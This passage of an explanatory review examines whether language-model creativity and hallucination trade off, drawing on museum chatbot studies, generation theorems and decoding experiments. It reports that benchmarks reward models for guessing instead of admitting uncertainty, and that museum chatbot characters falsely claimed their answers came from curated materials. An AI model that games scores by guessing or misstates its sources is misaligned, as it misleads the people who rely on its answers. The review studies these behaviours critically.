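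The styles did differ in how often they called a supplement effective. The doctors considered only three combinations effective: turmeric for joint pain, hyaluronic acid for joint pain, and black vinegar for high blood pressure. Precise called a supplement effective 81 times, so it was wrong at least 78 times. Creative did so 53 times and was wrong at least 50 times. Precise, which Parakhin described as the most factual style, therefore made more false claims that a supplement works. Liu and colleagues describe Creative's answers as longer and more exploratory, which may have left more room to express doubts.

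Many of the errors may have come from the search results. Across all three styles, 73 percent of the citations led to blogs, sales sites and other unverified sources. An answer that accurately repeats such a source can still be false, and changing the style or temperature setting doesn't correct the source's errors.

### Fewer models allow a choice of temperature

Companies have since taken the temperature setting away from many developers too. When Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* appeared, developers could still change the setting, but Google strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0. According to the guide, earlier models had often benefited from adjusting temperature to make output more creative or more predictable, but with Gemini 3 a temperature below 1.0 could cause loops or worse performance, particularly in difficult mathematics and reasoning. The warning about loops fits Roig's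 finding that several open-weight models got stuck most often at temperature 0.

According to TechDevNotes (2026), Google deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings on July 21, 2026. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and Google announced that later generations would return an error for requests that include them. Google Cloud now tells developers moving to Gemini 4 to remove them. For the Gemini 3 models, it explains that the model "manages its own sampling for optimal results", which could mean anything from one fixed temperature to one that changes with each token.

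OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted the temperature setting. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the models that preceded GPT-6.2, developers have to remove temperature and top-p unless they turn reasoning off. They can do that in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore have no usable temperature setting. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores all three sampling settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*. For Claude Fable 5.1 on Amazon's cloud service, temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

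A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so it isn't a cautious choice. If lowering the temperature were an important protection against invented facts, we might expect companies to keep the setting or fix it near zero. Google said it recommended 1.0 for reasoning performance, so its advice isn't direct evidence about hallucination, but it is consistent with the small effects that researchers have measured in current instruction-tuned models.

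Developers who want more predictable output now have to get it in other ways. Google recommends putting explicit rules for the task in a system instruction, which applies to the whole conversation. The change also makes the common claim about randomness harder to test, because outside researchers can't vary the temperature of many leading models. Most future experiments will probably have to use open-weight models.

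### Two museums and their characters

A chatbot's instructions and sources can make it dull even when its temperature setting is unchanged. *If These Walls Could Talk* (Løvlie, 2026) describes how this happened at two Danish museums that wanted visitors to talk with people from the past.

In 2024, the National Gallery of Denmark exhibited a chatbot that played the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen. To avoid misinformation, the museum worked with computer scientists to restrict the chatbot to a curated collection of sources. They used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and the model bases its answer on them. Løvlie reports that this made the museum very confident that the chatbot couldn't say anything untrue.

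It also left the sculptor with little to say. A Danish art critic complained of "polite and profoundly bland answers" and noted that the sculptor couldn't say what she loved or hated, or what she thought of her contemporaries. The museum printed cards with questions that the chatbot could answer, but Løvlie found that choosing from them felt more like browsing an FAQ than talking to an artist.

Løvlie attributes the problem to a basic dilemma for museums rather than to poor engineering, because making a chatbot more reliable may ruin the lifelike conversation that made it attractive. But the evidence that this dilemma is basic is limited to one critic's review and Løvlie's own description, with no visitor ratings or count of errors. Shuster and colleagues had found that giving a chatbot source passages could sharply reduce false information with almost no measured loss of engagement. The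 sculptor's main problem may have been that she had no way to respond when the sources didn't cover a question. The museum also seems overconfident, since none of Shuster and colleagues' chatbots avoided false information entirely.

The Workers Museum in Copenhagen tried looser restrictions. It had a display of mannequins representing workers on strike in the late 19th century, and most visitors walked past without stopping. In *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025) used ChatGPT to give the mannequins voices. They created three characters and told them all to base their answers on the museum's historical materials. The characters' instructions differed only in how to handle questions outside those materials.

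| Character | What to do when the materials don't cover a question |
|---|---|
| Lars | Say that he knows nothing about it and invite a different question |
| Jørgen | Change the subject to something the materials cover |
| Erik | No instruction |

Eight people aged 12 to 28 and two members of the museum's education team tested the chatbots. They spoke to the mannequins while a researcher typed their questions into ChatGPT. Most preferred Erik, whose answers were more expressive. They wanted to know about the workers' opinions, feelings and daily lives, but Lars couldn't tell them his favorite food or whether he had any pets. The two museum employees had worried about misinformation beforehand, but they also much preferred Erik and soon grew frustrated with Lars.

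The researchers found no factual errors in the answers to 108 questions. This is encouraging but doesn't establish that Erik was safe, because if he answered about a third of the questions, his true error rate could still be as high as 8 percent. The researchers also found 10 cases in which a character departed from its instructions. In several sessions, characters falsely said that information came from the museum's materials, which is an error even if the information is true.

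The engaging answers were also hard to get wrong. Erik never existed, so no record can contradict his answer about his favorite food, as long as a Danish worker of the time could have eaten it. People apparently enjoyed this unsupported elaboration. This is some of the more direct evidence that invented detail can make a chatbot more enjoyable to talk to, though the researchers recruited only a handful of testers, through their own networks.

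In a second round, Engstrøm and Løvlie compared two characters, Mads and Jens. Mads had historical materials and Martin Andersen Nexø's novel *Pelle the Conqueror*, and answered as the novel's main character. Jens had only factual articles. When one of the three testers, all 14-year-old girls, asked about their childhoods, Jens described poverty and cramped apartments in general terms. Mads said he had grown up in Sweden with his father, Lasse, after his mother died. The girl preferred Mads because the personal details made him seem more human.

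All three girls preferred personal stories to general descriptions of the period, and enjoyed hearing historical facts as part of a story. But they couldn't clearly tell how the two characters differed, partly because Jens talked about children and a family that weren't in his articles. The researchers counted 5 departures from instructions in answers to 38 questions.

Løvlie later wrote of the project that visitors and staff liked the chatbot better the less the designers restricted it. The results fit that description, but neither museum isolated the effect of sampling. The National Gallery restricted the sources, and the Workers Museum varied the instructions and the source texts. A chatbot with Lars's instructions would have had to decline to answer a question about pets at any temperature.

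### Presenting the chatbot as fiction

Løvlie proposes that museums stop trying to guarantee the truth of everything these characters say and present them openly as fiction. Mads's story about his dead mother is a hallucination if the museum presents him as a historical worker, but the same story is part of the fiction if it presents him as a character from a novel.

Some of Løvlie's students designed an installation of this kind for an exhibition about a Viking sorceress at the National Museum of Denmark. Visitors chose a rune carved on a stone, and a chatbot playing the sorceress recited a prophecy in a traditional verse form. Visitors could take the prophecy home on a postcard. Although the prophecies were unlikely to come true, nobody could accuse the museum of spreading misinformation. The chatbot only had to match a style, which Løvlie considers much easier for a language model than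 getting facts right.

Løvlie also suggests using fiction to teach visitors that accounts of history can conflict. The Workers Museum could let them question a striker, a factory owner and a police officer, each with a different version of events. A science museum could go further and create a fictional oil industry lobbyist, whose misleading arguments visitors would learn to recognize.

Fictional characters still need to be accurate when visitors want to learn about the past. Løvlie imagines a character from the film *Gladiator* explaining the Colosseum, and acknowledges that the more a conversation turns to real history, the more safeguards the museum needs. A poor Danish worker who says he loves sushi matters less in a novel than in a factual exhibit, but a mistake about working hours or wages would be harder for a visitor to spot. A fictional role can also be dull. On a website where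 users talk to objects from the British Museum, Løvlie asked a mummified animal to speak like a pirate. It replied that it was "far too dignified" and stayed serious and educational.

Visitors may not treat a fictional character as unreliable. In one of Løvlie's earlier projects, many people at an art museum trusted a questionable emotion-detection system more than their own memory of what they had felt. In another, software that labeled objects in artworks mistook open-heart surgery for a guitar, and visitors often didn't notice such errors or doubted their own interpretation instead. Løvlie accepts that it would be hard to make a chatbot signal its unreliability consistently without breaking character, because its answers vary so much. Engstrøm and Løvlie didn't test whether telling visitors that a character was fictional changed what they believed afterwards.

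## The mathematical limit on generating broadly without error

Some researchers have tried to prove that variety and accuracy conflict in any text generator. Their main result is that a generator that learns only from correct examples often can't produce every valid output without also producing some invalid ones. This limit applies to complete coverage, which is different from creativity. Later theorems show that a generator can cover a lot of the valid outputs with very few errors.

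### A game of examples

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) describe text generation as a game. A "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true ones. An adversary secretly picks one language from a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidates. It then reveals the strings of that language one at a time, in any order, as long as each string eventually appears. After each one, the generator produces a string and gets no feedback on whether it was right. The generator succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is new and belongs to the chosen language.

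Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every such list, some generator succeeds. This was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that identifying the adversary's language is impossible for most interesting lists. A generator can succeed without identifying the language because it only needs to find some part of it that is safe to use. In this game, a generator can produce new strings forever and eventually stop making mistakes, so producing new strings doesn't by itself require error.

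The weakness of their method is that the safe part may be small. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared this to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output, and left open whether a generator could avoid it. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) addresses this question using two definitions. A generator is consistent if its possible outputs eventually include only new, valid strings. It has breadth if they eventually include every valid string that it hasn't yet seen. Breadth therefore measures coverage, regardless of whether the strings are original or enjoyable to read.

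### An example with whole numbers

Suppose the strings are whole numbers. Language L₁ contains all the negative numbers and 1, L₂ also contains 2, and in general Lₙ contains all the negatives and the numbers from 1 to n. One more candidate, L∞, contains every whole number except zero.

A generator that produces only new negative numbers is always right, because every candidate contains them. But if the target is L∞, it never produces a positive number. A generator that can produce any number except zero would cover all of L∞, but if the target were L₅, it would keep producing errors such as 6 and 1,000, and no example would ever rule them out.

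Waiting for more evidence doesn't solve the problem. The adversary can reveal 1 and then negatives, as if the target were L₁. A generator with both consistency and breadth must eventually settle on exactly the unseen negatives. The adversary then reveals 2 and continues as if the target were L₂ until the generator settles again, then reveals 3, and so on. If the adversary also reveals every negative along the way, it eventually reveals every number in L∞, so L∞ could have been the target from the start. Yet the generator has returned infinitely often to a range that leaves out every positive number not yet revealed.

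A rough equivalent in ordinary text is a collection of documents that mentions five novels by some writer. Without a statement that these are all of the writer's novels, a reader can't tell from the documents whether there was a sixth.

### Why full breadth would reveal the language

The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers many more lists than this one. It states that consistency and breadth are impossible together under two conditions:

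1. No method can identify every language on the list from examples alone.
2. A computer can always decide whether a given string is among the generator's possible outputs.

The integer list meets the first condition. Identification requires each language to have a finite set of strings that rules out every smaller candidate inside it, and L∞ has no such set. If the largest positive number in a sample is 1,000, for example, L₁₀₀₀ also contains the whole sample. Language models meet the second condition because they write one token at a time. A computer can therefore check a string by following it token by token and seeing whether the model could have chosen each one.

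The proof shows that a generator with both properties would let us identify the language. Eventually, a string would be valid exactly when the adversary had already revealed it or the generator could produce it, so we could test any string for validity. We would pick the first candidate in the numbered list that agreed with our tests on the first hundred strings, then on the first thousand, and so on. Every wrong candidate ahead of the right one differs from it on some string, so the tests would eventually eliminate every such candidate. This would identify the language, which is impossible under the first condition.

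Kalavasis and colleagues proved this both for examples chosen by an adversary and for examples drawn at random. They also showed that a looser kind of breadth, which lets the generator miss any finite number of valid strings, is impossible if the generator's range must eventually stop changing. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, independently found a similar conflict using a list of integer languages much like the one above. Their proof doesn't need the second condition.

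The first condition matters more in practice because the conflict disappears when identification is possible, as it is for every finite list. It also disappears when the generator sees labeled examples of invalid strings. In the integer example, learning that 6 is invalid would rule out L∞ and every language from L₆ upward. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a reason to give models feedback after initial training. But the theorem assumes that the labels are correct, and human raters often miss false details.

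### How much breadth is possible with few errors?

Requiring every unseen string to be within reach at once is very strict. A milder approach is to rank the strings of the language, for instance by importance, and measure what share of the top n the generator ever produces as n grows. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), Kleinberg and Mullainathan's original method can score zero, but a later method always reaches one half and makes only finitely many errors.

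One half is less of a loss than it sounds, because the adversary also reveals strings and can get to about half of them first even if the generator knows the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) note in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* that the benchmark is C/(C + 1) for a generator that produces C strings per turn, which would be 90 percent with nine strings per turn.

The integer example shows how a few risky guesses can add a lot of coverage. Suppose the generator normally produces negatives, but guesses m + 1 once whenever a new largest positive number m appears. If the target is L₅, it makes one mistake, 6, and never guesses again because no positive number above 5 appears. If the target is L∞ and the adversary reveals the positives in order, the generator produces every positive number from 2 onward before the adversary does. Its range still never includes all the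 remaining positives at once, so the impossibility theorem holds.

This measure doesn't account for how long the generator takes to produce a string. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) gave each string a deadline based on its rank and counted it only if the generator produced it in time. For some lists, no generator that eventually stops making errors can guarantee coverage above zero, however late the deadlines are.

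To see why, suppose we rank the numbers so that negatives become increasingly rare among the top strings. The adversary reveals only members of L₅ for a very long time. A generator that must eventually stop making errors has to stop guessing numbers above 5, so it misses the deadlines for 6, 7, 8 and many more. The adversary can then reveal 6 and wait even longer.

In May 2026, Ganju and colleagues published a solution that lets the generator keep making errors, but at a rate that shrinks toward zero. Suppose the string ranked i must appear by step i³. By step 1,000,000, only the first 100 strings must have appeared. A generator that guesses at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made 1,000 guesses by then, which is enough to cover those strings. Even if every guess were wrong, the errors would be only 0.1 percent of its output.

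This works whenever the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. If the string ranked i is instead due by step 10i, then 100,000 strings are due by step 1,000,000, and covering even half of them by guessing takes 5 percent of the output. That share stays the same as the output grows, so the error rate can't shrink.

| What the generator must cover | Errors allowed | Best guarantee across all lists |
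|---|---|---|
| Every unseen valid string at once | Finitely many | Impossible for some lists |
| A share of the top-ranked strings, at any time | Finitely many | One half |
| The same share, with any deadlines | Finitely many | Zero |
| The same share, with deadlines that grow faster than rank | A share that shrinks to zero | One half |
| The same share, with deadlines in proportion to rank | A share that shrinks to zero | Zero |

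So rare errors can restore breadth, but only in the sense of covering half of a ranked list by fairly generous deadlines. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied collections with too many languages to number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For one such collection, a generator can eventually stop making errors but covers a vanishing share of the language, and allowing it any amount of hallucination doesn't improve the coverage. For others, a generator needs a certain error rate to succeed at all. The relationship between errors and breadth therefore depends on which languages are possible.

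A model might also cover half of all valid texts and still neglect a whole topic or style. Kleinberg and Wei measured coverage within every sufficiently large region, and found languages for which a generator that eventually stops making errors cannot guarantee any local coverage. When strings vary along two or more dimensions, there may be no best generator, because doing as well as possible on one candidate language can mean doing worse on another. Developers would then have to decide which kinds of text matter most.

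### Facts that appear only once

The game doesn't assign probabilities to strings, so it is little help in estimating how often a model will be wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) addresses the rate of errors on arbitrary facts that nobody could work out from other facts. In the paper's example, a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because reviewers called it divine.

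Their model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in real text. With at least 99 percent probability over the choice of training data, and under an assumption that limits how much unseen facts differ in probability, they showed that:

hallucination rate ≥ s − m − 300F/H − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, each with at most one such fact, and s is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. The term m is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true statements, and H is the number of plausible false ones.

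Suppose a million documents describe people's lunches, and half of them contain a fact found in no other document. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a perfectly calibrated model will hallucinate in at least 49.3 percent (0.5 − 0.007) of its statements about lunches.

Facts that appear once matter because their share is a good estimate of how often the next document would contain a fact missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to assign about that much total probability to unseen statements. Because it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

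The "must" in the title applies only to calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Further training can reduce hallucination while making a model less calibrated. But poor calibration doesn't by itself prevent hallucination, as Huang and colleagues' tests of overconfident instruction-tuned models show.

The result also doesn't apply equally to every kind of fact. Most published articles appear many times in a large collection of text, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why models must invent references. Naboulsi found that base models rarely fabricated citations while versions with further training often did, which also suggests another cause. If a model has a source document, it can in principle check each statement against it and drop those that fail.

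In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) later showed that, within the same framework, giving up calibration wouldn't be enough to avoid the problem. They call any output that isn't in the training data "innovation". If at most K statements are true and U are unseen, then on average at least 1 − K/U of the probability that a model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, this minimum is 99.9 percent.

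The result depends on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, so it doesn't prove that originality requires falsehood. A model that can do arithmetic breaks this assumption, because it can calculate that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it anywhere. "Innovation" also has little to do with creativity here, because even a random string of words counts as innovation if it isn't in the training data.

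Das and Srivastava tested the link on simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. However, they counted an output as a hallucination if people or language models thought it couldn't be a review, so a false but plausible review wouldn't count. They also suggest that feedback on outputs could reduce hallucination without reducing innovation.

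### Tests that reward a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier result to include questions and the answer "I don't know". They compared generating a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. They showed that a base model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misjudge statements, minus terms that are usually small. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

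A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, so further training could in principle stop models from guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 80 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the other 20 and scores 80. The other guesses, gets 2 of them right and scores 82, despite giving 18 false answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the guessing model would score only 64.

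Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their paper's authors, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They explain that a model can learn to guess because guessing raises its test score. Their explanation doesn't involve creativity, since this can happen even if nobody wants varied or entertaining answers. They recommend changing how the main tests score uncertainty instead of adding more hallucination tests.

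### An equation that assumes the conflict

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) deal with creativity directly in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. They state that creativity and factuality are "fundamentally at odds" and express this as:

A + αC = κ

A is accuracy, C is creativity, α is a weight and κ is the model's total capacity. If κ is fixed, any change in creativity must come with an opposite change in accuracy:

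dA = −α dC

With α = 0.5 and κ = 1, for example, raising creativity from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.7. The algebra is correct but only restates the first equation. Mohsin and colleagues introduce that equation as a framework that "posits" a fixed capacity and don't derive it from how language models work, so the conflict between accuracy and creativity is an assumption. If a better model or decoding method increases κ, both can rise. DoGe, the decoding method that Yang and colleagues tested, produced more varied and more faithful replies than ordinary sampling did.

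The weight α also has two incompatible roles. Mohsin and colleagues say it should be low for medical advice and high for fiction, which makes it a measure of what the user wants. But in the second equation, α determines how much accuracy the model loses for each unit of creativity, and that loss can't depend on what the user wants.

Their own discussion of uncertainty also contradicts the equation. They point out that when many continuations are valid, as in creative writing, a model can be varied and imaginative without being less correct. Creativity then rises while accuracy stays the same, which the equation rules out.

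Mohsin and colleagues also argue that a model restricted to its training data would produce nothing new, and that going beyond the data leads to hallucination. The first claim is true by definition, but only some new outputs are hallucinations. In the integer game, a generator that has seen the negatives down to −1,000 can produce −1,001, which is new and valid whichever language the adversary chose.

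### Where temperature fits in

Mohsin and colleagues cite the study by Peeperkorn and colleagues to support the claim that temperature and top-p control the trade-off. That study found only a weak link between temperature and the novelty of stories, and it didn't measure factual accuracy.

The theorems can't show how temperature affects the trade-off between breadth and accuracy. Without a cut-off, temperature changes how often a model produces each text, but not which texts it can produce. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues concerns only which texts are possible, so by their definitions a model has full breadth and lacks consistency at any temperature above zero. Verine and colleagues took frequencies into account and found that a higher temperature could even reduce coverage.

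Kalai and Vempala's result concerns frequencies, but it sets only a minimum error rate. Sampling from a calibrated model at a temperature other than 1 usually makes the output less calibrated, which lowers that minimum, though the actual error rate may rise, fall or stay the same. If a model has no information about somebody's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, changing the temperature leaves those probabilities equal, so the model will still name the wrong date 364 times out of 365 on average.

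## Experiments that change hallucination or creativity and measure the other

If creativity and hallucination have the same cause, a method that reduces one should also reduce the other. Researchers have tested this by changing a model and comparing its output before and after. This is better evidence of cause than comparing different models, which differ in many ways at once. The results so far don't support a fixed trade-off. Some changes seem to affect both creativity and hallucination, and others seem to change one without the other, but few of the studies measured both well.

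### Three ways to reduce hallucination

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) applied three existing methods for reducing hallucination to Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They expected the methods to make the models less creative, because creative thinking often relies on unusual associations that can look like errors.

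Chain of Verification makes a model check its own work:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It writes questions that would test the draft.
3. It answers those questions and recommends changes.
4. It writes a final answer.

If the draft wrongly gives Barack Obama's birth year as 1962, asking the model for the year in a separate question may reveal the error.

Decoding by Contrasting Layers, or DoLa, changes how the model chooses each token. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output determines the probabilities of the next token. DoLa also calculates probabilities from an earlier layer, picking the one that differs most from the last. It then favors tokens that became more probable between the two:

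score(x) = log q_last(x) − log q_early(x)

Here q_last(x) and q_early(x) are the probabilities of token x at the two layers. DoLa excludes tokens far less probable than the last layer's most probable token, so that it doesn't promote nonsense. Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is", and the early layer gives "Sydney" 0.60 and "Canberra" 0.20. The last layer gives "Sydney" 0.45 and "Canberra" 0.50. The ratio of last-layer to early-layer probability is 2.5 for "Canberra" and 0.75 for "Sydney". After rescaling these ratios to sum to 1, DoLa gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.77.

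The third method, retrieval, searched a collection of tutorials, documentation and existing programs for each programming problem and added the three best matches to the prompt. The researchers didn't use retrieval for stories, which have no obvious collection to search. They kept the temperature at 1.0 throughout, so changes in temperature don't explain the differences they found.

### What the creativity scores count

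Banerjee and colleagues measured convergent creativity, which means solving a problem within its constraints, and divergent creativity, which means producing different or unusual ideas. They used two benchmarks, one for programs and one for stories.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, introduced the programming benchmark, NeoCoder. It has 199 contest problems, each with about 30 solutions written by people. The prompt gradually bans up to five programming techniques, such as for-loops, to force the model to find another approach. The two scores are:

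convergent = share of programs that pass all tests and use no banned technique

divergent = average share of a program's techniques that no human solution uses

If a program uses five techniques and the human solutions include four of them, its divergent score is 20 percent. The program doesn't have to work, so hallucinated code could also raise this score. A call to a nonexistent function counted as a hallucination in Fan and colleagues' programming test, but it might count as a new technique here.

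*CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) is the story benchmark. A model receives a story written by GPT-4 and revises it to meet between 7 and 39 constraints. Many models can retell a good story from their training data, but a long list of constraints makes this harder. The main score multiplies the story's coherence by the share of constraints it meets, so a story with a coherence of 0.8 that meets 60 percent of them scores 0.48.

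Banerjee and colleagues used this as their convergent score for stories. Their divergent score was a version of distinct-n, which multiplies together the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are distinct. But Atmakuru and colleagues call distinct-n a measure of diversity. They score creativity by a story's quality under many constraints and by how slowly that quality falls as constraints are added. Diversity and creativity can differ greatly. In their tests of six models, the base version of OLMo had the most varied output by a measure based on token probabilities, but the lowest quality score with 39 constraints, at 0.20 compared with Gemma's 0.48.

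Language models also judged coherence and the constraints. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared automatic scores with human judgments of 200 stories, half written by people and half by language models, and found that automatic methods are clearly limited as measures of creativity.

### Verification raised variety and DoLa lowered it

The table shows approximate changes in the divergent score, relative to the same model without the method. The ranges cover different numbers of constraints.

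| Model and task | Chain of Verification | DoLa | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, programs | up to +12.5% | −2.5 to −1% | −3 to +1.5% |
| Mistral 7B, programs | −3 to +2% | −2.5 to +3% | −2.5 to +2.5% |
| Qwen-Coder 7B, programs | +2 to +4% | −1 to −0.5% | −0.5 to +1.5% |
| Llama 8B, programs | +2 to +4% | −1 to −0.5% | −5 to 0% |
| Llama 1B, stories | +5 to +8% | down to −8% | not tested |
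| Mistral 7B, stories | +2% | −3 to −2% | not tested |
| Llama 8B, stories | +5 to +8% | −3 to −2% | not tested |

These changes are relative, so they are smaller than they may look. A 12.5 percent rise, for example, would bring a divergent score of 8 percent to 9 percent. Convergent scores barely changed with any of the methods and showed no consistent trend.

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that Chain of Verification increases divergent creativity, DoLa reduces it and retrieval has little effect. On the programming task, the evidence against DoLa is that most models' scores fell, though only by tiny amounts. Retrieval lowered Llama 8B's score by up to 5 percent, a larger drop than DoLa caused in any model on this task, but it slightly raised some other models' scores. The researchers suspect that the search often found irrelevant material, because the contest problems are written as short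 stories and the documents are mostly technical.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they never measured hallucination, relying instead on earlier evidence that the methods reduce it. The convergent score for programs, which depends partly on correctness, barely changed, so there is no sign that the methods made the programs more accurate. DoLa might have lowered the divergent score by removing invented code, which would be an improvement. The stories can't show whether hallucination fell either, because invented events in fiction aren't hallucinations.

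It is also unclear why Chain of Verification helped. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that asking questions leads a model to explore alternatives instead of committing to its first idea, but they didn't test the steps separately. Still, the result counts against the idea that every method for reducing hallucination makes a model's output less varied.

To explain DoLa's effect, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would produce a divergent program. The classifiers worked better on early layers, whose predictions DoLa subtracts. The researchers then changed DoLa to boost the five layers most closely linked to divergence and suppress the five least linked. This raised the divergent scores of Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering their convergent scores. Each model needed its own classifiers, and the researchers didn't check whether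 the modified method still reduced hallucination.

### Varied correct answers from different layers

*Shakespearean Sparks* (He, Zhang and Cheng, 2025) measured errors and variety in the same set of answers. Four Llama models answered questions using each layer in turn, instead of only the last. The test used 600 questions from TriviaQA, a general knowledge dataset, and 256 from Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, all with at least three accepted answers. The models answered each question 50 times per layer, at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0.

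The hallucination score, H, is the share of answers that are wrong. For creativity, software groups the correct answers by meaning and counts the groups. The researchers rescale this count to run from 0 to 1, call it C, and combine the two:

balance = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × (1 − H)

Suppose one layer gets 20 of 50 answers wrong and has a C of 0.70, while another gets 10 wrong and has a C of 0.40. Their balance scores are 0.65 and 0.60, so the first layer ranks higher despite making twice as many errors. That ranking depends on the choice to weight accuracy and C equally. The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. If the layers' averages ranged only from 1.1 to 1.3 groups, that range would still count as much as the difference between no errors and all errors.

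| Model | Layer with the best balance |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4, at both temperatures |
| Llama 2 7B | 8 of 32, though not the very best at T = 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 of 32 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 40, or close to the best |

He and colleagues conclude that the last layer doesn't always give the best balance between creativity and hallucination, and that the best layer tends to come early in larger models. Llama 3 8B is an exception. They suggest using a much earlier layer in that model too, but only to save computing time.

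Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased both the creativity and hallucination scores of Llama 3 8B. Llama 2 13B had the highest creativity score of the four models and also a high rate of hallucination. The balance between creativity and hallucination differed between layers even at the same temperature, so a given amount of variety doesn't always come with the same rate of errors. He and colleagues' conclusion that creativity "always comes with hallucination" is therefore too strong. The four models come from different generations, so it's hard to attribute their differences to size. Lee and colleagues compared models trained on the same texts and found that larger models made fewer factual errors.

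The creativity score has the advantage of excluding wrong answers, as does Khona and colleagues' count of valid routes. But every accepted answer was already on a list, so a model could get a perfect score without producing anything original. "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" might count as two ideas if the software classified them as different enough.

The score could also reward hallucination, because an answer counts as correct if it contains an accepted answer, whatever else it says. "Canberra, which Queen Victoria founded in 1850" would pass, and the false detail might put it in a group of its own. He and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of creativity is narrow and leaves out novelty and originality in open-ended tasks. They measured something closer to diversity among correct answers. That is useful to someone who wants several possible answers and can check them, but it is weak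 evidence about imaginative writing.

### Strengthening the weights behind original answers

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) instead made models more original and then tested what else changed. Their method alters a model's parameters without further training. They applied it to six instruction-tuned models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters.

First, they gave each model creative prompts, such as "Surprise me", and plain ones, such as "Be precise". They scored how much each weight mattered by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals reaching it:

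importance = Σ |W| · ‖x‖

W is the weight, ‖x‖ is the strength of its input, and the sum covers all the tokens in the prompts. The researchers then selected weights that ranked high for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones, and multiplied them by 1 + α, so an α of 0.1 changes a weight of 0.50 to 0.55.

In one test, models had to list ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible. The changed models rose by up to 14 percentile points relative to human scores. They also repeated their most common answers less often. Before the change, those answers included "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" in all three model families. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that, of the tests it compared, this one best predicted creative writing, but none predicted how diverse a model's output would be.

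Schapiro and colleagues also had 720 people rate unusual uses for everyday objects and ideas for game show challenges. Some rated output from CreativityNeuro, and others rated output from activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it writes. Activation steering did about as well as CreativityNeuro on the noun test but didn't reliably improve the ratings. The table shows CreativityNeuro's average effect in standard deviations.

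| Rating | Change |
|---|---|
| Originality of uses | +0.36 |
| Surprise of uses | +0.43 |
| Originality of challenges | +0.40 |
| Creativity of challenges | +0.24 |

The suggestions became less useful. One changed model proposed using a book to make a marimba by hollowing it out and gluing in strips of wood. Raters found this very original and surprising, but less useful than the average suggestion they saw.

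The unchanged models already had this conflict. In their suggestions, usefulness had a correlation of −0.49 with originality and −0.64 with surprise. A method that makes suggestions more original could therefore make them less useful through this existing trade-off, without creating a new weakness.

A better method would offer combinations of originality, surprise and usefulness that the original model couldn't reach. Schapiro and colleagues tested for this with a measure called hypervolume, which grows when the best responses improve on one quality without losing as much on the others. Hypervolume was 15.2 percent larger after the change, but a difference at least this large would occur about 18 percent of the time if the method had no effect (p = 0.18). The study therefore doesn't establish that the models became better overall at combining the three qualities.

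The correlation of −0.49 shows a tension between novelty and value, the two parts of the usual definition of creativity. It can't show that original answers contain more hallucinations, because an answer may not be useful and still contain nothing false. A book marimba, for example, may be impractical, but suggesting one makes no false claim.

### Did originality cost knowledge?

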